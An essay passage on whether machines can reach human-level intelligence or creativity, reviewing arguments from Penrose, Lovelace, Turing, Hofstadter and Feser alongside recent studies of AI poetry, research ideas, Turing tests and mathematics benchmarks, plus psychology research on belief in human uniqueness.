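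The proposal still has supporters, including the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, who developed it with Penrose, but it remains a minority view. In 2024 researchers reported that rats given a drug that stabilises microtubules took longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic. That result suggests that microtubules may play some part in anaesthesia, but it does not show that they do anything a computer could not simulate, and nobody has found any such process in the brain.

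Penrose finds it hard to see why running a computation should produce experience. Chalmers objects that it is just as hard to see why a quantum process in a microtubule should, even if the brain uses such processes. He also thinks that readers who reject the argument from Gödel have little reason to accept the physics, though Penrose says he has other reasons for it. If Penrose is right, digital computers lack something that brains have, but engineers might be able to build a different kind of device that uses the same physics.

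### The cost of learning to be human-like

In 2024, *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, by van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, described the idea that human cognition is a form of computation as a useful tool for science. But the paper also claimed to have proved that creating a system with human-like or human-level cognition by learning from data is *intractable*. This claim is about what anyone could build in practice, so it leaves open whether the mind itself is a machine.

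A problem is intractable when the number of steps needed to solve it grows too quickly as the problem gets bigger. Suppose one method takes n² steps for a problem of size n, and another takes 2ⁿ. At size 100, the first takes 10,000 steps, which a computer doing a billion steps a second finishes almost instantly. The second would take the same computer about 40 trillion years.

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, working under very favourable conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes of human behaviour, each consisting of a situation and what a person did in it. She has to find a program A, no longer than a fixed limit, that does slightly better than guessing:

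Pr[A(s) ∈ B(s)] ≥ |B(s)| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, B(s) is the set of human-like responses to it, and B is the set of all possible responses. If 10 of 1,000 possible responses are human-like, random guessing succeeds 1 percent of the time. The program has to beat that by a margin ε(n), which may shrink as the situations get bigger, but not too fast. This standard is low, so a proof that she can't meet it would be a very strong result.

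The proof works by *reduction*, which means showing that a fast solution to one problem would also give a fast solution to another that is known to be hard. The hard problem here is called Perfect-vs-Chance. It supplies examples that pair a string of 0s and 1s with a single 0 or 1, and it guarantees that one of two things is true. Either some short program predicts the final digit perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to say which. Computer scientists have shown that this is intractable, given standard assumptions. The reduction then goes roughly like this:

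1. Suppose Dr Ingenia has a fast method for learning human-like behaviour.
2. Give her method the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each string as a situation and each final digit as a behaviour.
3. Test the program that her method produces on new examples.
4. If it beats chance, a perfect short program must exist. If it does not, there is none.
5. Her method has therefore solved Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Since no fast method can do that, her method cannot exist.

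In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) identifies the mistake in step 2. Dr Ingenia needed a method that works on human behaviour, but step 2 gives it examples that might follow almost any pattern a computer can generate efficiently. A method that learns human behaviour could fail on those examples, because human behaviour is far from arbitrary. When people play chess, for example, their moves nearly always follow the rules, which excludes most conceivable patterns before any learning starts.

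Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, shows the flaw in the proof by replacing "human-like cognition" with "recognising the images in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would imply that learning to classify those photographs is also intractable, yet a neural network learned to do it well in 2012. It would even imply that learning to tell dark images from bright ones is intractable.

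The theorem could still be correct if Dr Ingenia's method had to work on every such pattern, but it would then show only that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists have accepted since the 1980s. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that the real task must be at least as hard as they calculated, because they made Dr Ingenia's task easier than any real engineer's. Guerzhoy replies that they made it easier in some ways but may have made it much harder by requiring the method to handle patterns that people never produce.

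One way to repair the proof would be to find a human behaviour that is as hard to learn as the hardest patterns. People can follow complicated procedures, including ones that scramble a message so that nobody can work backwards from the result. But they usually do this with pen and paper, and a learner that could see the intermediate steps might find the task much easier. Hiding a secret key from the learner would make the task impossible, but it would give us little evidence about whether a machine could learn to think.

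A successful proof would also have to account for learning methods that suit particular kinds of data. The network that succeeded on ImageNet had a structure well suited to images. There may be a structure that suits human behaviour equally well, but no one may ever find it. Guerzhoy does not claim that human-like cognition is learnable, and the question remains open. Even a valid proof about imitating people would not settle whether a machine could do the same work in a less human way.

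To prove that learning human behaviour is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues would first need a precise mathematical description of human behaviour, which Landgrebe and Smith think nobody will ever have.

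## Can machines do what was thought to need human creativity?

No theorem settles what machines can produce, but people can look at what they have produced so far. The English mathematician Ada Lovelace made the best-known prediction about this in her 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that it had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. She thought it might compose elaborate music if someone could express the relations between notes in a form it could work on. But by her reasoning, the originality in that music would belong to whoever supplied the rules.

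Turing replied in his 1950 paper that Lovelace had only Babbage's design to go on, and it gave her no reason to expect a machine that thought for itself. He also asked how anyone can be sure that their own "original work" did not grow from a seed that a teacher planted. Some people said a machine could never surprise them, and he answered that they wrongly assumed that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. For example, a programmer can know every rule in a program without knowing what the program will do.

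His suggestion at the end of the paper answers Lovelace more directly. He proposed building a simple "child machine" and teaching it, and noted that the teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside the pupil. Such a machine can do things that nobody knew how to order it to do. DeepMind's engineers could not have told AlphaGo, their program for the board game Go, how to beat a champion, because they did not know how themselves. It learned from records of human games and by playing against itself. People still chose the game, the training method and the goal, as a defender of Lovelace can point out, but parents and teachers also give human artists a great deal, and nobody concludes that the artists add nothing.

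### What counts as new

The British cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, who wrote *The Creative Mind* (1990), defined a creative idea as one that is new, surprising and valuable. An idea can be new to history, or new only to the person who has it, as when a child works out alone that two odd numbers always add up to an even one. Boden treated whether an idea changes the rules of its field as a separate question. A composer who writes another fugue works within existing rules, but Arnold Schoenberg changed them by giving up musical keys. Mathematicians also changed the rules of their field when they dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and found that other geometries were possible.

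AlphaGo's most famous move, played in the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, was new or nearly new to Go. AlphaGo estimated that a human would choose it about once in 10,000 times. Commentators first suspected a mistake, but the move helped AlphaGo win the game. Lee won the fourth game with a move that AlphaGo had rated about as unlikely. Both players found these moves within Go's fixed rules.

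If X is creativity, premise 2 could therefore be false for new ideas within a field and true for changes to the field's rules. Whether premise 3a is true also depends on which kind of creativity the speaker means. Hardly anyone founds a new geometry, so a person can be generally intelligent without doing so. But an AGI that could do the full range of human intellectual work would need to be able to found one, because some people have.

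### What people said machines could not do

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the American cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program would be able to beat everyone at chess unless it was generally intelligent. He thought such a program would be "just as temperamental as people", and might say that it was bored with chess and would rather discuss poetry. In 1997 Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

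Hofstadter had already given up the claim by then. After Deep Blue won a single game against Kasparov in 1996, he told the New York Times, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." This amounts to withdrawing premise 3a for chess, without crediting the machine with thought.

Music troubled Hofstadter more. In 1979 he had written that a program would have to make its own way through the world, and feel what it experienced, before it could write music like Chopin's or Bach's. In 1981 the composer David Cope began work on Experiments in Musical Intelligence, a program that took patterns from a composer's scores and recombined them into new pieces. At a 1997 concert at the University of Oregon, an audience heard one piece by Bach, one by Cope's program and one by Steve Larson, a music professor. The listeners picked the program's piece as the real Bach and thought Larson's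 was the computer's.

In a 2023 interview, Hofstadter said that language models had made some of his core beliefs collapse and that he expected machines to eclipse people before long. The same year, he complained in The Atlantic about the empty prose GPT-4 had produced in his name. He could dislike what the models wrote and still be alarmed by how quickly they had improved.

Others have set dates that turned out to be too late. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut guessed that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go, and it took 19. In a 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, machine-learning researchers gave a median date of 2026 for a machine that could write a high-school history essay worthy of a high grade. Language models could do this by about 2023.

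Optimists have a poor record too. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, predicted in 1958 that within ten years a computer would be chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued. Marvin Minsky expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be substantially solved within a generation of 1967 (Mitchell, 2023, *How do we know how smart AI systems are?*). These forecasts missed their deadlines, though some came true decades later. Hofstadter's forecast about chess cannot come true later, because it was about what a winning program would *need*, and a program without it has already won.

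More recently, Gary Marcus has listed errors made by language models. According to the LessWrong post *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, in 2020 he published a set of easy problems that GPT-2 got wrong, and GPT-3 solved most of them. He then listed 15 that GPT-3 got wrong, and GPT-4 solved most of those. Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* quotes his reply that models are now more likely to get any given example right, but the underlying problem remains. This distinction is reasonable, because later models can learn the answers from a published list, and only fresh questions of the same kind can show whether the weakness has gone. But Marcus is making the current-methods claim, so neither result would be evidence for or against a permanent spark.

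### Poems and stories

Turing's first sample question for the imitation game was a request for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge. His imagined witness declined, saying it never could write poetry. Brown University's *Elephants Don’t Write Sonnets* (2026) notes that ChatGPT writes sonnets on demand but argues that something is still missing.

In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry* (2024), Brian Porter and Edouard Machery tested whether readers could tell AI poems from human ones. They asked GPT-3.5 for poems in the style of ten poets, from Chaucer to the living American poet Dorothea Lasky, and used the first ones it produced rather than picking the best. Each of 1,634 people then read five poems by one of the poets and five AI poems in that poet's style. They correctly identified whether a poem was written by a human or a machine 46.6 percent of the time, slightly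 worse than chance. A second group of 696 people rated the AI poems higher on most qualities, although readers gave a poem lower ratings when told it came from a machine.

Most of these readers knew little about poetry. Porter and Machery suggest that they liked the AI poems because those were easier to understand, and mistook the difficulty of the human poems for the incoherence of a machine. So the experiment shows that a fairly weak model could please ordinary readers, but not that it could write as well as T. S. Eliot.

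Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon (2025) used more demanding judges in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*. Writers with graduate training in creative writing competed against ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini at writing passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. The judges, 28 experts and 131 ordinary readers, compared pairs of passages without knowing who or what had written them.

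When the models worked from instructions and examples, the experts strongly preferred the human writing. The odds ratio for quality was 0.13, where 1 means no preference and below 1 means they preferred the human writing. After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the machine's passages, with odds ratios of 1.87 for quality and 8.16 for faithfulness to the author's style.

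Trained readers consistently recognized the machine prose in the first version but not in the second. However, the task was to write short imitations of a style an author had already invented, so the result is evidence about working within rules and very little evidence about changing them.

Judging passages one at a time also hides how similar they are to one another. For *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) had about 300 people write very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as more creative on average, but those stories were also more alike. An editor who has read many such stories may therefore find their ideas less original than someone who reads only one would.

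### Research ideas, on paper and in practice

Scientific ideas can be tested more strictly than stories because someone can try them out. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto began with written proposals. They recruited 49 language technology researchers to each write a proposal on one of a set of topics, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write proposals on the same topics. A model rewrote all the proposals in a uniform style so that reviewers could not identify the source from the prose. Then 79 researchers reviewed them blind.

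On a scale of 1 to 10, the reviewers gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a statistically significant difference. They rated the AI ideas slightly less feasible, but that difference could have been due to chance. The model's ideas were repetitive here too, with only about 200 distinct ones among the 4,000 rough ideas it generated per topic.

The follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), had 43 researchers carry out randomly assigned ideas from the first study. Each spent more than 100 hours and wrote a four-page paper, which other researchers reviewed without knowing whether a human or an AI had come up with the idea. Scores for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality fell much further for the AI ideas than for the human ones. The AI's lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored slightly higher on several measures.

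On its own, the first study would suggest that a machine had better research ideas than professional researchers. The second suggests that many of the machine's ideas only sounded good. Boden's definition requires value as well as novelty, and reviewers evidently cannot judge an idea's value very well until someone has tried it. However, the human ideas were only slightly better, and they came from specialists. A defender of premise 2 must show a gap that no machine could close, and these studies found a small gap for a model from 2024.

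### Passing for a person

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, then both at the University of California San Diego, have run the best-known recent versions of Turing's game. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) and *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) report trials simpler than Turing's, in which a judge talked to one partner, human or machine. In the second, judges identified GPT-4 as human 54 percent of the time and real people as human 67 percent of the time.

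In 2025 researchers released results from Turing's original three-party game, in which the judge questions a person and a machine together, and the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published them in May 2026. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) describes the design. The judges and human witnesses were 126 students in one study and 158 people from an online platform in another, and each conversation lasted five minutes. In some games the researchers gave the model a persona, telling it to act like an introverted young person who knew internet slang. A replication with 205 new people extended the conversations to fifteen minutes.

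| System | Picked as the human, 5 minutes with persona | 5 minutes without persona | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% | Not tested |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 56% | 38% | 56% (with persona) |
| GPT-5 | Not tested | Not tested | 59% (with persona) |
| GPT-4o | Not tested | 21% | Not tested |
| ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot | Not tested | 23% | 17% |

A judge who could not tell the machine from the person would pick the machine half the time. The judges picked GPT-4.5 73 percent of the time, so they found it noticeably more convincing than the real person. Turing predicted only that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70 percent chance of choosing correctly after five minutes, which means the machine would be picked at least 30 percent of the time. Both GPT-4.5 and LLaMa exceeded 30 percent even without a persona.

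The winning models did not show off their knowledge, and judges tended to think a witness was human when it made small typing errors or did not know something. Turing partly foresaw this, since he expected a machine to make deliberate arithmetic mistakes. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness" and that these are not the kinds of problem-solving he thinks Turing had in mind.

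The persona also gives some support to Lovelace's side. Bergen observes that the models can appear human but may not be as good at working out how to do so, and in this study the researchers worked it out for them. The test still refutes the prediction that no machine could manage such a conversation, but it is weak evidence of originality.

### New mathematics

A correct proof is correct no matter what produced it, so charm is less likely to mislead people judging a machine's mathematics than people judging its conversation. The research institute Epoch AI built FrontierMath, a collection of unpublished problems with definite answers that a program can check. The hardest problems, in Tier 4, are at the level of professional research. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best system solved about 5 percent.

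Epoch AI (June 2026), in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, later published a corrected set of 43 Tier 4 problems after finding errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. QbitAI (September 2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the new set. It then solved the one problem that no AI had yet solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it can no longer separate the best systems. Epoch has disclosed that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to many of the problems, so there is reason for some caution.

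Someone had to know the answer to each of these problems to set it, so a system that solves one has produced something that is, at best, new to itself. People looking for mathematics that no one has done before have turned to the problems left by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed hundreds of them, many still unsolved.

In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Tony Feng and colleagues (2026) tested a Google system on 700 Erdős problems that a public database listed as open. After human experts checked the output, the researchers had results on 13 problems. Five seemed to be new solutions that the system had found by itself. For the other eight, it had found published solutions that the database had missed. The researchers concluded that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than hard. They also warned of "subconscious plagiarism", in which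 a model reproduces a proof from its training text without anyone noticing.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reject such results as evidence of general intelligence, citing the mathematician Terence Tao for the view that the proofs mainly reflect fast searching and recombining of known techniques. They are probably right about many of the proofs. But mathematicians also spend much of their time recombining known techniques, and journals publish the results if they are new and interesting. In Boden's terms, the machine has worked within the rules of the field, which is more than Lovelace's objection seems to allow.

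Some critics say that language models can only interpolate, or fill in between examples they have seen, and never extrapolate beyond them. In the comments on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), one reader says there are strong theoretical reasons to believe this, but adds that most of what people do is interpolation too, even in science. Another replies that the distinction is hard to apply. It is easy to see whether a single number, such as a temperature, falls between earlier ones. But when each example consists of thousands of numbers, a new one almost always falls outside the earlier range in some respect, so nearly everything a network does with new input counts as extrapolation.

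The largest release of machine mathematics so far came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented 722 manuscripts by a model the company has not released. The same model was behind OpenAI's September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that the manuscripts include a result about the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. Another manuscript claims to prove the Hodge conjecture, one of the most famous open problems in geometry, for a particular class of shapes.

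Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI says that the others could contain errors. Even for the Lean proofs, mathematicians have to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim and that nobody had proved it before. Checking all 722 manuscripts will take a long time. If a substantial number of the important results turn out to be correct and new, it will be very hard to argue that machines cannot produce valuable new mathematics, though it would still be unclear whether any of the manuscripts introduced a new method.

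### Unfamiliar games and unfinished research

ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a system handles tasks it has not seen before. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, built it from small interactive games without instructions, so a player must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all the games. According to ARC Prize, the best of the leading models scored 0.5 percent when the test came out in March 2026, and by July Claude Opus 5 had reached about 30 percent.

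*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) gives two scores for the same model on the same day. They differ because of the *harness*, the software that passes the game to the model and manages what the model keeps track of. Astra scored 62.7 percent on the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, and 99.9 percent on a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing long inputs.

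The lower figure is the fair one for comparing models. But Premise 2 is about machines, and a model with its supporting software is still a machine, just as a person with a notebook is still a person. The higher figure therefore counts against the claim that no machine can work out unfamiliar rules, as long as the extra features were not designed around these particular games. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI. The games are also small, and they have a right answer, which a scientist's decision about what to study next does not.

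Evidence from open-ended research is less impressive. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering and ran the experiments to a result without difficulty, but the researchers who had done the original work rejected both results. The team repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the outcome was similar. As with the research ideas that lost their lead, the work looked better before experts examined it. Two cases are very few, and researchers may prefer their own way of answering a question, but these researchers were also unusually well placed to see what the agents had missed.

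A dispute about an enzyme shows how hard it can be to say who discovered something. In September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. The New York Times then asked, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, how much of the discovery was Claude's. A group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If so, the group already knew at least part of what seemed new. Claude may still have made a contribution, but identifying that contribution would require a record of what the group knew and when it told Claude.

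### "The evidence is clear"

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* in February, argues that this kind of evidence is already enough to answer yes, and calls the evidence "clear". It was written by two philosophers, Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the machine learning researcher Mikhail Belkin, and Leon Bergen, a linguist and computer scientist. The paper defines general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do, with real competence in many fields.

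Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, summarises the three levels of evidence they use. The first is basic literacy and conversation good enough to pass a Turing test. The second is expert performance, such as winning gold medals at international olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several subjects. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. They say the best language models have reached the first two levels, and that demanding the third would be unfair because very few people reach it.

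They also accuse sceptics of retreating after each success by predicting that machines will fail at something slightly harder. This is fair to say of someone who claims that machines cannot write essays, then that they cannot write good ones, and never asks why the earlier prediction failed. But retreating can also be a correct response to evidence. Hofstadter was right to stop thinking that chess required general intelligence, since Deep Blue plainly did not have it.

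Quattrociocchi and colleagues, including Marcus, make the opposite accusation, that enthusiasts have weakened the standard for AGI. They say the term originally meant flexible competence across a wide range of situations, including new ones, and that Chen's group has replaced this with good marks on tests. They cite a study in which language models and people often agreed about how reliable a news source was, but the models stayed confident where the evidence was thin and people were more cautious. This weakness could matter in any job that depends on knowing when to be unsure. They also cite an economist's estimate that AI will add no more than 0.66 percent to total productivity over ten years, but this is rather indirect evidence, because firms can be slow to adopt a capable machine. Neither the study nor the estimate suggests that the weakness is permanent.

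Several philosophers objected to the definition. Commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Daniel Story points out that Chen's group defines general intelligence by what humans can do, but calls it bias when critics mention tasks that need a body. The group's example was the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Another commenter, Will Conner, replies that Hawking still had a body and goals of his own, and that a general intelligence may have to form new goals when circumstances change. Chen's group had compared the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. An oracle that answered every question correctly would be extremely useful, but a chief executive also has to notice which questions to ask.

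*Turing cycles* (2026), a philosopher's blog post, doubts that the question has a single answer. Human-level intelligence is a mix of abilities, so the answer may be yes in one sense and no in another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, similarly expect AI to be superhuman in some areas and subhuman in others. A reader at Leiter Reports cites the statistician Gary Smith, who asked language models to draw a possum and label its parts. They drew the animal well but placed the labels more or less at random, with "ear" pointing to a foot. Another reader thinks this is an engineering problem that companies will fix within three years.

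This mixed record makes it risky to argue from one failure or one success. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) criticises researchers who assume that a system either thinks at the human level or does not think at all, and who therefore take failure on a harder logic puzzle as proof that a model does not reason. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) warns against treating success on existing benchmarks as proof of general intelligence, because they do not test everything it involves.

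### Good output from the wrong process

Other critics accept much of what the machines can do but deny that it shows intelligence. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also at Daily Nous, uses the example of a giant look-up table with a prepared reply to every possible conversation. Its answers could be as good as a person's, yet nobody would call the table intelligent. It would need far more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe, since 26 letters and a space allow 27¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴³, possible messages of just 100 characters. Maudlin says that the table's size doesn't matter, because the example only has to show that something can give good answers without being intelligent.

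Maudlin is right that they can. But people would have had to work out the replies before putting them in the table, and he says himself that the intelligence belongs to those people. That cannot explain how a machine finds a proof that nobody had before. Maudlin can still deny that the machine is intelligent because it works too differently from a person. That would be a claim about the process, like Searle's about the Chinese room, and an employer could not use it to judge what the machine could do.

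Alfredo Vannacci (2026) makes a related objection in *AI and the human mind*, published in *Nature*. He says that we have no complete explanation of how human minds work, but we know that language models work by statistically predicting text. In his view, that mechanism is enough to explain what they do, so we need not suppose that they understand anything. He allows that AGI is possible in principle, but would want evidence of behaviour that the known mechanism could not fully explain.

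Vannacci's test sets a strange standard. Engineers know how they trained the network, but they are still finding out what it learned to do, as the experiments with "spider" and "ant" showed. If neuroscientists one day explained every human action by the firing of neurons, people would fail the test too. He could reply that people need no test, since the concept of intelligence comes from them. That would exempt humans, but a machine could then count as intelligent only while its makers could not explain it.

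Edward Feser, a philosopher in the tradition of Thomas Aquinas, is the critic who comes closest to the spark objection. In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, Feser (2026) says that Chen's group has defined intelligence so broadly that an imitation would qualify, like a miner who defines gold as any yellow metal and then calls his pyrite gold. For Feser, intelligence is the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. In his view, doing mathematics or science usually follows from this ability but is not the ability itself.

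He compares AI to stage magic. We know Penn and Teller are not performing real magic, however good the trick, because we know what kind of methods they use. Similarly, he says, computers handle only syntax, as Searle argued, so a better program is only a more convincing simulation.

The comparison with a magic trick works better for understanding than for results. A magician who pretends to saw an assistant in half leaves the assistant in one piece, but a machine that "pretends" to prove a theorem has produced a real proof if every step is correct, and mathematicians can use it. Feser could be right that the machine understood nothing, but the proof would still be valid.

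### What a success can refute

The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson gave Turing an early version of this problem. In a 1949 lecture, he said he would not accept that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet or compose a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt". ChatGPT can write a sonnet, but Jefferson also required that feeling produce it, and readers cannot tell from the poem whether it did.

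Bayes' rule shows what separates his claim from Hofstadter's forecast about chess. Let S be a version of the spark objection, and let E be some impressive thing that a machine has done. Then:

odds of S after E = odds of S before E × P(E | S) / P(E | not S)

Hofstadter's forecast implied that a narrow program would almost certainly not beat the world chess champion, so P(E | S) was close to zero and Deep Blue's victory discredited the forecast. A good sonnet, however, is just as likely if Jefferson's claim is true as if it is false, so the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. The same holds for a thousand sonnets or 722 correct manuscripts. A person can therefore keep this kind of belief after each such success without being stubborn or dishonest.

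If S makes no difference to how likely a machine is to write the sonnet, find the proof or run the company, then a machine's lack of S is no reason to think it will fail at these tasks. No benchmark can then refute premise 2, but premise 3a loses its support. A reader of Feser's post asked him, more or less, whether there is any particular behaviour that computers will never show because it requires intelligence. Another reader replied that Feser was not making a claim about behaviour at all. If that is correct, Feser's argument is compatible with a machine that does all of our intellectual work.

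A defender who wants to keep 3a has to name something that machines will not do. One good candidate is the invention of quantum mechanics, which *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) asks whether we owe to some special ingredient in our minds. Such creativity changes a field's rules, and no result from 2026 is a clear example of it yet. Someone could test whether a machine is capable of it by training a model only on what physicists had written by 1924 and checking whether it arrived at the theory that Werner Heisenberg and others began to publish in 1925. If it did, premise 2 would fail for the most demanding sort of human creativity. A failure would be harder to interpret, because there may be too little text from before 1925 to train a capable model, and because nearly all the physicists of the time also failed to find the theory.

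## Why do researchers find the objection convincing?

Finding out why a researcher believes in a human spark affects how much weight their opinion deserves as evidence, but it does not refute the belief, because people can hold true beliefs for bad reasons. If the interviewees who told Gates that AGI will never happen were mostly expressing a hope, the number of them who said so is weak evidence about whether AGI is possible. The same is true of people who say AGI is coming soon because they want it to.

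### Reasonable grounds for doubt

AI researchers spend much of their time studying failures, such as a network that does well in tests and then misreads a slightly altered photograph. The public mostly sees finished products and demonstrations, so researchers have evidence of brittleness that other people lack. Many of the people Gates interviewed wanted to see further advances before treating AGI as a real possibility. That is a sensible attitude to an unproven technology, but anyone relying on a failure from 2022 should check whether current systems still fail that way.

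The field also has a history of broken promises, including early forecasts by Simon, Newell and Minsky that missed their deadlines. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's research council that AI had achieved far less than its supporters had promised, and British funding shrank. In the late 1980s, a commercial boom in programs built from experts' rules collapsed. Researchers call these downturns AI winters, and some of Gates's interviewees worried about another. This history is a good reason to distrust new deadlines but a weaker reason to conclude that AGI will never arrive, since computers did eventually win at chess.

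Hype gives researchers another reason for caution. After a dispute like the one over Claude and the enzyme system, a scientist may reasonably discount the next company announcement. But it would be a mistake to treat a claim as false because the person making it has a product to sell.

There is also no agreed theory of mind that could settle the matter. SciTechDaily's *We may never know if AI is conscious, says Cambridge philosopher* reports the philosopher Tom McClelland's view that the debate over machine consciousness is still split into two main camps, roughly the functionalists and the biological naturalists. Even Leon Bergen, one of the four academics who claimed in *Nature* that AGI has arrived, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building such capable systems. Without a theory, nobody can rule out a spark or show that machines must lack one. The honest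 answer would be "I don't know", but 21 of Gates's 97 interviewees said only that AGI will not happen.

### The wish to be superior

Turing suspected that some resistance to thinking machines came from fear. He described a "heads in the sand" objection, which holds that the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that they cannot. He thought that people rarely put it so openly, but that most who considered the question felt it. In his view, they like to think that humans are superior to the rest of creation, and would prefer humans to be "necessarily superior" because then they could never lose their position. This would help explain the appeal of premise 2, since it is much more comforting to believe that machines can never do something than that they cannot do it yet.

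Turing guessed that the feeling was strongest among intellectuals, who value thinking more than other people do. He thought the argument too weak to need refuting and suggested consolation instead, perhaps in the transmigration of souls.

Bergen's co-author Mikhail Belkin told Johnson that the subject is emotional because it challenges human exceptionalism, as Copernicus and Darwin did. The comparison may describe how people feel, but it can't show that they are wrong. Copernicus and Darwin had evidence for their theories, and claims about AGI also need evidence.

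Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, psychologists then at Stanford University, became interested in these reactions when AlphaGo was beating the world's best Go players. They noticed that people seemed defensive and kept turning to what AI still could not do. Simmons (2023), in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*, describes how they tested whether news about AI changes what people think it means to be human:

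1. They listed ten traits that people share with AI, such as using logic and remembering things, and ten distinctively human ones, such as having a sense of humour and feeling love.
2. They asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each. The gap was small for the shared traits and large for the distinctive ones.
3. About 800 other people read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees.
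4. These readers then rated how essential each of the 20 traits is to being human.

Participants who had read about AI rated the distinctive traits as more essential than those who had read about trees did. Santoro and Monin report the same effect across four experiments with nearly 5,000 participants in total, in a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology.

Santoro and Monin had also expected people to consider traits shared with machines less central to being human, but readers who learned that machines were good at logic still considered logic just as central. The experiments suggest why certain candidates for X come to mind when AI is in the news, but they did not measure belief in premise 2 or premise 3. Someone can think that love is essential to being human and still believe that a loveless machine could run a company. Santoro and Monin collected their data before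 ChatGPT made language models familiar, and they ask whether regular users still feel threatened.

Later experiments found other reactions. In *Large Language Models Have Divergent Effects on Self-Perceptions of Mind* (2024), Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone studied people who had just encountered ChatGPT. According to a summary by the psychologist who writes as pilyoung, the participants began to question whether the human mind was unique, even in its capacity to feel. PsyPost describes 2025 experiments in which a robot with emotional abilities led people to rate other humans as less human, though the effect reversed when the robot had superhuman powers.

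People who feel threatened by robots do not always reject them. For *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025), researchers showed people a video suggesting either that robots could have conscious minds or that they could not. Those who saw the first video thought robots threatened human distinctiveness more (an average rating of 5.06, against 4.08). Yet they also expected to be more comfortable in shops and restaurants with robot staff, and were more interested in having a robot as a companion. But *Identifying Barriers Hindering the Acceptance of Generative AI as a Work Associate* (2025) reports that people with a stronger belief in human uniqueness were less willing to work with generative AI. This is a correlation, so the belief may not cause the reluctance.

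### Art with an AI label

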